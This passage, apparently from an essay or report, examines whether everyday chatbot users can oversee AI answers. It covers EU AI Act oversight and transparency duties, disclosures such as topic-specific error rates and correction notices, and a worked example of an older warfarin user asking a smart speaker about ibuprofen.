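Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but are less pessimistic. They cite cases where human operators caught automated systems' errors, and research on training and design that could help more people do so. Their conditions make the disagreement more practical, because designers can ask which condition a user lacks and whether anything could supply it.

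### What only the user knows

A good argument for user oversight is that users know their own circumstances better than any provider does, including which country they live in, which letters they have already received and which foods make them ill. A tester at a company could confirm that an answer about housing rules is right for England without knowing that the person asking lives in Wales.

This advantage means that providers can't do all the oversight alone. Sterz and colleagues likewise mention the hope that people may judge unusual individual cases better than AI systems do.

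But a user has to know which of their circumstances matter. The person in Wales can spot the error only if they know Wales has its own rules. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, many participants left out details the model needed, even though they had the full description of the symptoms in front of them.

Users know the facts of their own situation, and a doctor or a well-designed chatbot may know which of those facts are relevant. A chatbot can ask for them before it answers, with a question such as "Which part of the UK do you live in?" This uses what the person knows without relying on them to notice an error afterwards, so it also protects people who never check answers.

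### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act doesn't make everyday users the overseers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. A general chatbot that answers a question about arthritis at home is not among the examples, although an AI component in a medical product could be covered.

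The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes the people who carry out this oversight as those "to whom human oversight is assigned". The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must give them the necessary competence, training and authority. The definition of a deployer, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity". The Act therefore requires a bank to give training and authority to an employee who supervises a loan system, but doesn't require anyone to do the same for a customer using a chatbot at home.

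Article 50 applies much more directly to chatbots. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the rule also covers voice assistants and companion devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026. The table gives the current ones.

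| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, with duties for deployers | Make effective oversight by assigned people possible | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
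| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output as artificially generated | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

None of these rules requires a provider to tell everyday users how often its chatbot is wrong. Article 50 requires that users be told the system is an AI, and a provider can comply without mentioning accuracy. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but those instructions go to deployers, and a general chatbot used at home usually doesn't count as high-risk.

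EU consumer protection law bans misleading claims and the omission of important information that consumers need to make a decision about a product. US federal law bans deceptive business practices. A company that advertised "99% accurate medical answers" without good evidence could break either law. A company that makes no claim about accuracy has no general duty under these laws to publish an error rate, but hiding a serious known fault could still count as misleading.

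The amended AI Act gives users an indirect route to oversight. The EU's AI Office now enforces the Act for most chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it can act on a complaint. It can order a company to give it access to a system, inspect premises, bring in outside experts and impose fines. These powers give it causal power and epistemic access that no individual user has, so it is close to the kind of institution Green has in mind. However, the Office's job is to enforce the Act, and a chatbot that gives a user the wrong pension date would not normally breach it.

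### Four disclosures that might help

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little for someone who opened a chatbot on purpose. General notes about its weaknesses don't reliably help either. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how 508 people perceived the chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels about a chatbot's tendency to flatter changed what people thought of it but did not reduce its influence.

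More specific information might work better. None of the interface experiments described earlier tested the four disclosures below with everyday chatbot users, so the benefits of these disclosures are still predictions.

Error rates for different subjects could help people decide which answers to check, unlike a single overall rate. Take again the person who asks 1,000 questions in a year and gets 20 wrong answers. Suppose 900 are on general subjects, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100 are about medicines and benefits, with a rate of 15.5%. If the person has time to check 100 answers and every check works, checking at random would catch an average of two errors, while checking all the answers about medicines and benefits would catch an average of 15.5.

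It is hard to choose a fair test. HealthDay (2026) reports a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, in which experts rated half the answers on health topics prone to misinformation as problematic. Machine Learning for Science (2026) appears to describe the same audit and adds that 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. The chatbots are long out of date, but the gap shows how a provider could publish a flattering figure by testing its model on closed questions, even though most people ask open ones. An independent body would need to set the questions and repeat the test for each new model.

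**Notices of model changes.** A user's past experience is a poor guide once the provider has replaced the model. Carol had seen 500 answers and believed her chatbot was right 97% of the time. If a new model then makes three errors that she notices in ten answers, her estimate drops only to about 96%, because the old answers outweigh the new ones. If a notice of the change led her to give her old belief the weight of just ten answers, the same three errors would lower her estimate to about 84%.

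The notice would have to say what had changed. "We have improved your assistant" may well be true for most tasks, but it gives Carol no reason to be careful. A useful notice might say that the new model is more accurate about travel but makes more mistakes when reading photographs. Pesenti and colleagues' face-finding experiment hints that announcing an update encourages a fresh start, but everyone in it heard the announcement, so there was no comparison group.

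A chatbot provider could send corrections to people who received a wrong answer, much as car makers contact owners when they discover a faulty part. If the provider confirmed that its chatbot had been giving an outdated rule about a benefit, it could search its records and message the people who had received that rule. This would help users who never doubted the answer, and give them some of the feedback they otherwise lack.

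The students in Jones and colleagues' study became much less willing to follow a bad chatbot once they learned the correct answers, so corrections could well change behaviour. They could also drive people away from a chatbot that was still worth using, which gives providers a commercial reason not to send them. Users might also come to assume that any uncorrected answer was right, even though the provider can correct only the errors it knows about.

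Privacy is another obstacle. The provider would have to keep conversations and search them for sensitive subjects, and a message about a medicine might appear on a screen the whole family uses. The provider also couldn't reach someone who had used the chatbot without an account.

A chatbot provider could tell users whether it confirmed an error they reported and what it did about it. This would show them that reporting errors has an effect and might encourage them to do it again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, links good oversight to a sense of making a meaningful contribution. Pyae suggests that seeing a correction take effect may matter more to users' sense of control than making the correction.

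When a user's report is mistaken, the reply should explain that too. Otherwise, a user who rejected a correct answer would learn nothing and might conclude that the provider ignores complaints. A public list of confirmed errors would reach more people, and journalists and researchers could use it to see how quickly the provider fixed them.

Of the four, corrections seem the most useful for errors with lasting consequences, such as a wrong pension date. They reach people who neither check nor report, while the other three depend on the user reading a notice or taking action. A correction would probably arrive too late for someone who will act on an answer within the hour.

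### A 78-year-old asks about a medicine

Edith is 78 and takes warfarin, which reduces blood clotting. Her knee hurts, so she asks the smart speaker in her kitchen whether she can take ibuprofen. A good assistant would ask what other medicines she takes. Suppose this one instead replies that most adults can take ibuprofen for a few days with food. That is broadly true, but taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

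Edith knows she takes warfarin, but she doesn't know that this matters for a painkiller she can buy in a supermarket, so she neither mentions it nor doubts the answer. She lacks epistemic access even though she has relevant information that the assistant doesn't. Her knee pain also gives her a reason to welcome the reply.

The reply was spoken, so Edith has no link to open. She could ask a second assistant. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using AI to describe images, found that participants sometimes compared answers across apps when accuracy mattered. But if Edith asks the same incomplete question, the second assistant may give the same incomplete answer, and the agreement would reassure her.

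She is free to refuse the tablet but has no reason to, and she has nothing to report. If she becomes ill a few days later, she may not connect the illness with the conversation, and the provider's records will show a short exchange with no complaint. Even if her daughter reports it, a reviewer may judge that the assistant answered the question correctly as asked.

The law gives little help to an everyday user who already knows she is talking to an AI. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act entitles her to be told this, but Article 14 does not assign anyone to oversee her conversation.

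A published error rate for questions about medicines might help if she had heard it beforehand and remembered it. A notice that the model had changed would probably make no difference, and a correction would come after she had taken the tablet. Showing people what happened to their reports can't help someone who has nothing to report.

Two other measures would help Edith in time. The provider could make the assistant ask about other medicines before answering any question like hers, and test whether older people understand that question when they hear it. Edith could also make it a rule to ask her pharmacist every question she has about medicines, even when she doesn't doubt the assistant's answer. The pharmacist may already have a record of her warfarin and would know to ask about other medicines. Unlike Edith's rule, the provider's change would also protect everyone else who asks the same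 question.
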